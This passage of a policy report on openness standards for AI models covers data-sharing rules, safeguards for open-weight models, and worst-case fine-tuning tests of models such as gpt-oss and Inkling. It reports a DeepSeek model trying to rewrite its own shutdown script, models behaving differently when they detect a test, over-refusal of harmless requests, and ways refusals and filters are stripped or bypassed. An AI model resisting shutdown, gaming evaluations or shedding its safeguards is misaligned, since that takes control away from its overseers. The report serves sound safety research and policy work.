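White and colleagues argue that full transparency requires every dataset, including those used for testing. In its report on the Definition's launch, BigDATAwire (2024) called the lack of such a requirement a gap that would eventually need filling. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* calls the open-source perspective a good start but not enough for data, which also concerns people in fields such as education and culture.

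The practical reason to publish training data, rather than only describe it, is that people can then search it. They need the text itself to check whether it contains benchmark questions, a patient's records or examples planted by an attacker.

Descriptions can also be wrong when everyone is honest. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a near miss. Apertus is a family of language models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The team had stored its text across personal directories with no master list, so the first training run of the smaller model silently left out the English quality-web, mathematics and code collections. The model's text scores fell, and the team discarded the run and started again. A description of that run based on the plan would have listed data the model was not trained on.

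The Open Source Initiative replies that a rule requiring all the data would be unworkable. Laws that allow developers to train on data often forbid them to pass it on. All Things Open gives the example of the European Union, whose exceptions for text and data mining permit training on copyrighted works but not redistributing them. Privacy law protects medical records, and the public domain differs between countries, so a developer may be confident of its own right to use a text and unable to promise the same to someone abroad. The Initiative therefore asks for different things from different kinds of data:

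- *Open data*, which anyone may copy and reshare: the developer must share it.
- *Public data*, which others can inspect while it stays online: the developer must say where to find it.
- *Obtainable data*, including data for sale: the developer must say where to get it.
- *Unshareable data*, such as personal information: the developer must describe it in detail, so that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records.

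The duty to share open data comes from the Initiative's answers to questions. The Definition itself requires only descriptions and lists. Graders could therefore disagree about a developer who describes open data but doesn't supply it, depending on whether they apply those answers or only the Definition's text.

The Initiative also denies that training data is equivalent to source code. People who modify a finished model rarely start from its original data, and the volunteers who studied existing systems judged the code for training and data processing more important for modification than the data itself. This argument is convincing as it applies to modification, because fine-tuning a finished model requires none of its original training text.

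But the Definition also includes the freedom to study, and here the critics have the better argument, because a description omits whatever its author overlooked. The "substantially equivalent" test doesn't help much, because the Initiative hasn't specified how close the copy must be, and checking whether a skilled person could build one from the description would take a full training run.

The Initiative predicted that a rule requiring all the training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Recent releases are partial evidence against this. The Apertus team trained version 1.0 on 15 trillion tokens of openly documented text in over 1,000 languages, and K2-Horizon was also released with training data. However, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail models released with only their weights.

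The amount of data available to such projects also depends on how strictly they treat consent. For MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, the Apertus team considered keeping only pages from websites whose instructions to crawlers it had on record, which would have discarded about 96% of the collection. The team instead dropped only pages from sites known to have opted out, which removed about 2%. If a court or regulator required something like the stricter rule, the Initiative's prediction would be much more plausible. The prediction already holds in medicine, because no amount of public web text can replace patients' records.

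### Grading Apertus 1.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro

Apertus 1.5 continues the training of version 1.0 and adds images and sound. It consists of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. CSCS (2026) announced the release on 24 July, and the technical report followed in October. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model.

| Component (class) | Apertus 1.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
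|---|---|---|
| Architecture (III) | Yes | Yes |
| Final weights (III) | Yes, after accepting terms | Yes |
| Technical report (III) | Yes, since October | Yes |
| Evaluation results (III) | Yes, apart from details of some danger tests | Yes |
| Data card (III) | Public list of datasets and their licences | Doubtful, as DeepSeek has not disclosed how it collected the data |
| Training code (II) | Yes | Methods described in the technical report |
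| Inference code (II) | Yes | Independent programs could run it on release day |
| Evaluation code and data (II) | Yes, apart from criteria for danger tests | Can't raise the class without training code |
| Datasets (I) | Yes, many through links | No |
| Preprocessing code (I) | Yes | Can't raise the class without datasets |
| Intermediate checkpoints (I) | Major ones | Can't raise the class without datasets |

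DeepSeek-V4-Pro fails the Open Source AI Definition whatever its licence, because the Definition requires developers to disclose where their data came from and how they obtained it. Under the Model Openness Framework it reaches Class III at best, since describing the training methods does not substitute for releasing the code. Even Class III is uncertain, because a data card should cover the collection process and a strict grader could decide that DeepSeek hasn't supplied one.

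Apertus 1.5 is a candidate for Class I and for a "yes" under the Definition, but a grader could object on several grounds.

To download the weights of the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* from its Hugging Face page, people have to log in, share their email address and username, and agree to an acceptable-use policy as well as the Apache 2.0 licence. The first freedom in the Open Source AI Definition is to use a system without asking permission. A lenient grader would treat agreeing to the policy as a formality and grade the Apache licence, while a strict one would point out that someone who rejects the policy can't download the files from that page.

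The policy's content also matters. In *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum about the first version of the model, one member objected to a clause that makes anyone who uses the model protect the two universities against legal claims arising from that use. The member thought this could amount to an extra restriction, though this was a personal opinion and not a ruling by the Initiative. The section on licences covers the larger question of whether a licence may restrict use at all.

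Xu and colleagues use the gate to tell people who run the model about updates, which partly addresses the problem that fixes don't reach downloaded copies. The Swiss AI Initiative also asks users to fetch new weights every six months, because it handles requests to delete personal data by changing its filters and releasing the model again. Apache 2.0 lets recipients pass the weights on, and nothing technical forces them to add their own gate. The publisher of *Apertus v1.5 8B Text*, a repackaged version for software that can't yet load the original, chose to copy the gate.

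A second objection is that copying the framework's benchmark rule into a standard would penalise developers for careful safety testing. The framework requires developers to publish any custom benchmark in full, even at Class III. The Apertus team checked by hand whether its models would help someone build chemical or biological weapons, among other things, and withheld the criteria because malicious people could use them, though it offers a report of the review on request. Read literally, the rule would deny Apertus any class, while a developer who had never run such tests would have nothing to publish and would lose nothing.

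Graders could also disagree about the *optimizer state*, the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight. Class I requires it for key intermediate checkpoints "when applicable". The Apertus team keeps it only at the boundaries between training phases, because it makes up about 90% of a checkpoint. Without it, a checkpoint of the larger model shrinks from about 1.2 terabytes to 132 gigabytes. The team didn't need the saved states to begin training version 1.5, which started with a fresh optimizer state, but it used states saved from version 1.0 in the experiments that set the larger model's learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights.

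Another weak point is that the framework accepts links to data. Many of the image datasets behind Apertus are lists of web addresses, and the team downloaded the pictures from the original sites. Some of those pictures will disappear, so a grader a few years from now may find that a dataset available in 2026 no longer exists. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges the same problem for public data and hopes that communities will develop ways to preserve the data.

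Finally, the grade depends on the date and on which documents the grader reads. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 in July, with the technical report, benchmark results and intermediate checkpoints to follow "in the coming weeks". On that day the release lacked two requirements for Class III, though it was already progressing toward Class I.

In August, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded the summary of training data that the Apertus team had prepared for the EU. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives the summary a C for transparency, with a score of 54%. The summary scored about 2% on data collected by crawlers, because it mentions crawlers but gives no details. By contrast, the OSAI Index, a European catalogue that checks releases component by component, recorded that the team had released the training data for version 1.0 and documented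 its use. Both could be right, since the lab graded a summary and the index graded a release, but a buyer who saw only the lab's grade would get a very different impression from one who saw only the index.

### What the grades do not measure

Neither scheme measures how dangerous a model is, and the Open Source Initiative calls responsible development "a separate conversation". Apertus gets a higher openness grade than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but appears to pose less risk. Xu and colleagues say that the main protection against misuse of Apertus is its limited ability, not its safety training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is one of the two leading open-weight models in AISI's cyberattack tests.

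The classes are also a poor guide to how easily people can misuse a model. Class III already includes the files needed to run and fine-tune the model, so most of what the higher classes add does little to help someone misuse a copy they already have. A rule that banned Class I releases of capable models but allowed Class III releases would punish developers for being transparent and still let them release the dangerous file, the model's weights.

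Early checkpoints are a partial exception. Xu and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model harmless requests that sound harmful. It refused 3.6% of them after the first stage of fine-tuning and 81.5% after the later alignment stages. The Apertus team published the earlier checkpoint too, so someone who wants a more compliant model can download it. This saves them some work, but people with the final weights can often remove the refusals anyway.

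Dangerous training data is a more serious exception. Releasing it matters little if the data is already on the public web, as the Apertus datasets are, although a tidy collection is easier to use than scattered pages. The risk is greater when a developer has trained on material that isn't public, such as unpublished laboratory protocols for working with viruses. The dataset contains the original text, whereas a model learns it imperfectly and may garble it. Anyone with the dataset can also use it to fine-tune a different model, including one whose developer deliberately left that knowledge out.

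Material that a developer has removed may be the hardest case. LF AI & Data recommends publishing training data both before and after processing, so if a developer filters out text about weapons, anyone could isolate that text by comparing the two versions. Publishing only the filtered version would not fully solve the problem, because Class I also requires the preprocessing code. If that code includes a filter that recognises dangerous text, someone else can run it over the public web and keep what it finds.

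The schemes only partly allow for this. LF AI & Data asks developers to document any limits on sharing data "due to privacy or sensitivity", but doesn't specify whether a release with such limits still qualifies for Class I. The Open Source AI Definition accepts a description in place of data that a developer can't share. The Initiative's examples concern privacy and law, but danger could also be a good enough reason. The Definition requires the complete code for filtering the data, with no such exemption. A release that withheld this code for safety reasons would meet neither the Class I requirements nor the Definition.

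A sharing standard could keep the framework's list of components but let developers withhold a dangerous dataset, filter or test without losing their grade. They would have to describe what they withheld and let an independent reviewer inspect it.

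## Limiting dangerous capabilities before release

A developer can safeguard a model by running protective code around it, training it to refuse harmful requests, or limiting what it learns. A hosted service can use all three methods. Once the weights are public, anyone running the model can leave out the surrounding code and retrain the model to stop refusing. Researchers have therefore turned to limiting what the model learns, since anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model.

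### Filters and refusals

A filter released with a model's weights saves companies that want a safe product from having to build their own, but malicious users can delete it, as with Stable Diffusion's filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) therefore omits such filters from its survey of safeguards for open-weight models.

Refusals do stay with the weights, because the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it also declines similar requests it has not seen before. But a model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. Refusal training changes how it responds without erasing much of what it knows, and more fine-tuning can change the response again. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes research that calls the change a "wrapper" around abilities the model still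 has. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, which makes the open-weight model Inkling, cites a finding that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork might do this without noticing. They also point out that once someone has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, everyone else can download it. The largest models are expensive to fine-tune, but only one person has to pay. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

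Some models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. NIST reports that in a joint British and American evaluation, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits.

### Removing knowledge from a finished model

*Unlearning* means training a finished model to remove its knowledge of a particular subject. The developer collects text about that subject and text about subjects the model should retain, then trains the model to perform badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. In a version called circuit breaking, the training disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material and preserves that activity for everything else.

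*Tamper-resistant training* prepares the model for attacks. In some versions, the developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights each time to make it less effective. In others, the developer disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave properly anyway.

Neither method has held up well. Developers often report that these defences survive fine-tuning on thousands of hostile examples. Casper and colleagues find that even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. The defences may fail partly because developers train against a narrow class of attacks, so an attacker can try a different one. Late stages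 of training may also be limited in how deeply they can remove what a model has learned, though nobody has shown this.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes text on a dangerous subject from the data before training, so the model has no hidden knowledge of it for later fine-tuning to restore. However, the developer may discover only after a long and expensive training run that the filter missed too much.

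O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model got all the text, but for the others the team removed documents about "dual-use" biology, which has peaceful uses and could also be used in weapons.

The full filter had two stages. The first flagged training documents that contained at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on threat-related biology. The second checked the flagged documents with a smaller model that the team had trained to separate worrying biology from ordinary biology. Over 90% of documents never reached the second stage, so filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

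The team's strictest version skipped the second check and discarded every document the word list flagged. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pre-training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the second check only in the final stage and removed 5% of the documents there.

To measure what the models knew, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge closely related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. It also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

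The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. The team then fine-tuned them on the same 24,453 documents in two passes, totaling 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The Wikipedia result may be more useful for a sharing standard, because most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in weapons.

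O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology when they tested common sense, reading comprehension and 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam that covers law, history and the sciences. They acknowledge that the filters also discarded a lot of harmless text, which may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

### The limits of *Deep Ignorance*

Withstanding 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is a large improvement on earlier defences, but an attacker could run many more. The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two chips and used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, and therefore about 1/1,800 as much computing. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They ran the attacks on their own models and warn that different attacks might work better.

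They place more hope in the difficulty of finding suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to put together than a harmless stand-in. That is plausible for biological weapons, where much of the expertise is scarce. But nobody has measured how much text an attacker would need or how good it would have to be, and Casper and colleagues treat the question as open.

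A filtered model can also use information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters depends on what a model adds to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it probably adds little, since a person who can find the right passage can read it too. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts search the literature better than novices, and a model that knows biology might also search better than one that doesn't. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

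The team also tried training models on false information about biological threats, aiming to teach them errors as well as withhold accurate information. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning the filtered models on the false text often raised their test scores. The team suspects that the biology-like text helped the models use clues in the questions.

The main result also may not apply to the largest models. The team's models handled only text, had no training as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of similar size. Thinking Machines suggests that a more capable model might infer what the developer had filtered out. Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and they think success may depend on details of the method that developers often don't publish.

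Filtering training data seems to limit what a model knows but not its *propensities*, such as a tendency to write abuse or comply with harmful requests. Models trained on text with the toxic parts removed have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they come from a small number of documents, which a developer can find and remove, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing any particular facts.

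### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with coding

Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than virology. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and a model can learn that skill from ordinary code.

Moonshot tried to limit the ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed this ability improving steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and to a set of security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Before release, it removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

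Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. In the test, each model gets a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed vulnerability. It has three attempts to make the program run code it chooses, with the program's usual defences on. The targets include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open-weight models.

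| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version with that data had scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and removing it reduced that gain by only about a sixth. Attackers can usually try more than one target, so a model that succeeds four times out of five is nearly as useful to them as one that succeeds nine times out of ten. The released version, with the data removed, also matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, although neither model finished the hardest simulated network.

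Most of the skill probably came from general training in coding and long tasks. Maier goes further, writing that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems overstated, since the reinforcement learning included security tasks, but the model's high score after those tasks were removed supports the broader point.

Filtering might still work for hacking despite this result. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the start. A developer who did the same for security might get a larger drop in hacking ability, but the model might also be worse at programming, because much of the text it needs to learn from is about how programs fail. Casper and colleagues list this problem among their open questions, and use offensive hacking and defensive security as their example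 of capabilities that are hard to separate.

Moonshot did achieve something narrower. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would push the limits of cyber capability. On Moonshot's test, the cuts brought K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open-weight model, which the uncut version would have outscored. Whether that is enough to justify a release is a separate decision.

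### The cost to defenders and researchers

Computer security teams need the same skills as attackers, and vaccine researchers need to know about viruses. If developers remove this knowledge from open-weight models, a criminal may find another source while a small hospital's security team goes without. Tse and colleagues count defence among the benefits of open weights, because defenders can adapt a model and run it on their own systems without depending on a few closed providers. Thinking Machines cites the team that fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities and won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military research agency DARPA.

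One reply from supporters of filtering is that filters can be more precise than those used so far. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much so that they would not miss anything, and they regard better accuracy as an engineering problem that developers can solve.

Another reply is that a filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge when someone supplies it, which is a weakness of filtering but also helps legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could connect it to a specialist database for trusted users only. A virologist with a downloaded model could do something similar by giving it the relevant papers. This works well for facts but much less well for hacking, a skill that no single document contains.

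Thinking Machines would give vetted defenders and researchers access to the more capable model before, or instead of, publishing its weights. Defenders could use it early to find and patch flaws, and some could fine-tune it on the provider's computers. Safety researchers could examine its internals. This would help established organisations most. A volunteer who maintains old software may never pass the vetting, or even hear about it, and would again depend on a closed provider.

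Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations check their software, especially old systems that get little attention. K3.1 Pro is probably still good enough for that because the cuts were small, but that also left attackers with the same ability.

The replies are fairly convincing for biology because the material is specialised, few users need it, and those who do can supply it themselves. In computer security, far more people need the skill, and filtering has so far removed little of it. A standard that required large reductions in that skill would deprive defenders of a lot for an uncertain benefit.

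Filtering limits safety research less than it might seem, because O'Brien and colleagues published models trained with and without the filter. Researchers can compare a model that never learned a subject with one trained to suppress it.

### What a standard can require now

Casper and colleagues sort technical safeguards for open-weight models into five categories, ranging from training data to use after release, and describe 16 unsolved problems across them. They don't propose rules. The table gives our judgment, based on their evidence, of what a standard could reasonably demand today.

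| Category | Ready to require | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Filtering of specialised knowledge with weapons uses, and a report on what the developer removed | Filtering as proof of safety, or as the main protection against hacking |
| Tamper-resistant training and unlearning | Nothing specific; developers can add it as an extra layer | A minimum number of steps that a safeguard must survive |
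| Model tampering evaluations | Some worst-case testing before release | One agreed set of attacks that gives comparable results |
| Staged deployment | A period of limited access before full release | Splitting a model between the user's device and a server, or locking it to particular hardware |
| Model provenance and forensics | A statement of which earlier model the release builds on | Watermarks that survive modification, or routine proof of how a developer trained a model |

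Filtering should be required only for models capable enough to be dangerous, since it doesn't make a small model safer if that model can't help anyone build a weapon. Developers also need to know the standard before they start training. Those who build on another company's weights can filter data only for the training stages they run themselves, as Moonshot did when it started from K3, and should have to disclose this.

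A minimum number of steps is easy to write down, but it would mostly reward developers for testing their safeguards against weak attacks, because the results vary so much with the attacker's method and data.

Reporting is the easiest part to require, but developers neglect it most often. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, how they filtered it, or how they checked the effect. Developers can report these details without publishing the dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code but withheld their dataset of filtered text as a precaution.

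Maier suggests asking other developers for the kind of comparison Moonshot published, between a model trained with the cuts and one trained without them. This is affordable when the cuts affect only the later stages of training. If they affect pre-training, the developer would have to pay for a second full run, which is unlikely for a very large model. Comparing two small models would be much cheaper, but it would be weaker evidence about a large model, which might be able to infer what its developer had removed.

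## Testing the model as others will be able to run it

A developer who has tried to limit a model's dangerous abilities still has to find out which ones remain. Tests of the hosted product measure the model and the provider's filters together, so they don't show what the downloaded model can do on its own.

A provider's filters can make a large difference to test results. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model tried to 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report. DeepSeek's new policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights.

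Testing the bare weights is better, but it still covers only one version of the model. Other people will train it further, edit its weights, compress it or merge it with something else. *TamperBench* (2026), which describes a suite of tests for modified models, warns that safety evaluations often stop at the original model, which makes its safeguards look stronger than they are. Tse and colleagues want developers to consider the whole range of variants a release makes possible. Nobody can test them all, so in practice testers build a few variants about as dangerous as a capable misuser could make. If those are acceptable, less dangerous ones should be too.

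Developers rarely test their models this way. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study of Inkling.

### The steps of a worst-case test

1. *Choose the dangers and the people.* The tester picks risk domains, usually cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and describes who might misuse the model. That person's skills, money and time determine how much effort the rest of the test needs.
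2. *Remove the hosted safeguards.* The tester runs the weights without filters or monitoring and trains away the refusals. Otherwise a model that won't answer looks like one that can't.
3. *Draw out the strongest performance.* Testers call this elicitation. They give the model suitable tools, plenty of time and repeated attempts, and fine-tune it on the dangerous subject or a harmless stand-in.
4. *Compare it with reference models.* The same tests on models that people can already use show how much the release would add.
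5. *Have outsiders repeat the work.* They may find something that the developer missed or had no wish to find.
6. *Record what is still uncertain.* This includes attacks that nobody tried and results that could be noise.

Elicitation is the hardest step to judge, because no score can show that testers have found everything the model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as necessary for assessing the worst case, but says it is still unclear how to estimate it rigorously.

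### An early example: gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an imagined attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could do a lot of further training on an existing one.

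The team studied biology and hacking. It left out self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far below a worrying level. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance cut refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without hurting the model's general ability. For biology, the team then trained the model to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For hacking, it used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated networks, and blocked websites that contained solutions.

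The main reference model was o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, High means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The team also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Result for the modified gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the other three |
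| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a non-profit | About level with o3 on average, and 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional hacking challenges | Below o3, and within the margin of error of the unmodified model |
| Simulated networks | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

Several other methods raised the hacking score by at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but an intruder making them on a live system would probably be detected.

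In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much with hacking, where the model had never refused and mostly failed by managing its time badly or giving up too soon.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the modified model did not reach High in either domain. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

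The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven, because the team didn't fine-tune them or give them the same tools. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, so if anything the team overestimated the risk it added. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring, because it helps only if o3 really was below High. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pointed out that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which asks a model to find errors in laboratory procedures, so the judgement that o3 was below High depended heavily on that one test. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore check that gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, but they had no way to confirm that o3 was weak enough.

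METR reviewed OpenAI's method under a non-disclosure agreement and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations (METR's table adds up to eight). METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, and cases such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result.

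The scores quickly became outdated. No model could get through the simulated networks unaided in 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's networks show how much open-weight models have improved since. The study's design is still useful, and so is the detail OpenAI published about it.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model that accepts text, images and sound, on 15 July 2026. The company did not consider it one of the most capable models, so the main question was whether publishing the weights would add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. Thinking Machines tested Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, in three ways.

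Its internal tests had three tracks. The first tested whether the models could both recite and apply knowledge about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second covered ordinary misuse, both in direct requests and when the models were using tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. On every track, the results were in line with those of other open-weight models.

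Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release:

- *Scale AI* looked for ways to make it break the company's rules on general misuse.
- *Handshake AI* tested how it treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders.
- *FAR.AI* tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons.
- *Apollo Research* looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was in a test.

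The third part was a fine-tuning study meant to bring out worst-case capabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions variants with suppressed refusals, which the company used to estimate what the model could do after someone removed its safeguards. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk.

This assessment went further than OpenAI's in one respect. Wallace and colleagues had admitted that test scores might miss other features that make a model more useful to an attacker, such as ease of fine-tuning. Thinking Machines asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its customisability or its accessibility would make a harmful ability easier to use, even if the ability was not new. Hardware limits that accessibility somewhat. Even the compressed version needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, or four of NVIDIA's B300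 chips, which rules out a home computer but not a rented server.

The published evidence is thinner, though. The model card gives Inkling 78.0% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, a test of how safely a model handles harmful requests. The five other open-weight models in the card score between 36.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and 77.6% (Nemotron 3 Ultra). These scores are for models with their refusals intact, but an attacker would remove the refusals first. The card gives no scores for the refusal-suppressed variants, so readers have to take the most important result on trust. The programmer Simon Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

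The card reports that Inkling still sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or put indirectly. The card recommends that companies add their own filters when they build products on the model.

### How a test goes wrong

The most common mistake is to stop testing while scores are still rising with extra computing, training or attempts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites work by AISI in which larger computing budgets led to more success on hacking tasks, so earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated the models. Wallace and colleagues plotted their scores against effort for this reason. Having many copies of the model vote on an answer made no difference in biology, which is some evidence that those scores had reached a limit, but success in hacking kept rising with the number of attempts.

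A completed test may reveal little about a model's abilities if the model refused to answer the questions. On one set of long biology questions, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after further training it beat the human expert baseline. METR therefore asked OpenAI to report refusals separately from failures, and a standard could easily require the same.

Training a model not to refuse can also damage it. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* finds that many such models generalise poorly, are hard to steer and behave inconsistently. If the modified model does worse than the original on ordinary tasks, its dangerous-capability scores are probably too low.

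Even a thorough test can go out of date, because the tools around a model keep improving. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a basic browser and terminal, and cited other studies in which more elaborate software had improved results by tracking progress and dividing up the work. If the same weights score higher when retested with newer tools, the earlier test is out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. Once a model has been downloaded, its developer can't control what tools other people build for it, or recall the weights after a bad result. Retesting is still worthwhile because it warns defenders and corrects the baseline for the next release.

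Benchmarks can also miss the obstacles someone would meet in practice. This often exaggerates the danger, because answering questions about a laboratory procedure is easier than carrying it out. One warning sign is a gap between written and practical tests. For example, gpt-oss answered many biology questions well but fell short of experts at finding faults in procedures. One remedy is to run a trial with people. Zhang describes one from March 2026 in which novices who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only an internet search. But those tasks, like the benchmarks, tested knowledge, so the trial doesn't show that the novices could have done the laboratory work.

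A benchmark can err in the other direction by leaving out the skills that matter. The hacking exercises used to train gpt-oss included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. When every model scores zero, as on the simulated networks, the test can't show which is closest to succeeding. Testing one model by itself also misses harm that comes through other models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

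Finally, some models behave differently when they are being tested. Tse and colleagues report that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A tester may notice this when a model's written reasoning mentions a test, or when its behaviour changes as the scenario becomes more realistic, but the absence of such signs is only weak evidence that the model would behave the same way in real use. Fine-tuning a model on the task should help reveal abilities it is holding back, because the training rewards success. It is less useful for finding out how the model would behave when left to itself.

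Because of these failures, a test that finds a dangerous capability is more informative than one that finds none. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that existing tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A test report should therefore state the strongest attack the tester tried and how much effort went into it, so readers know what "no dangerous capability found" covers.

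### Matching the test to the attacker

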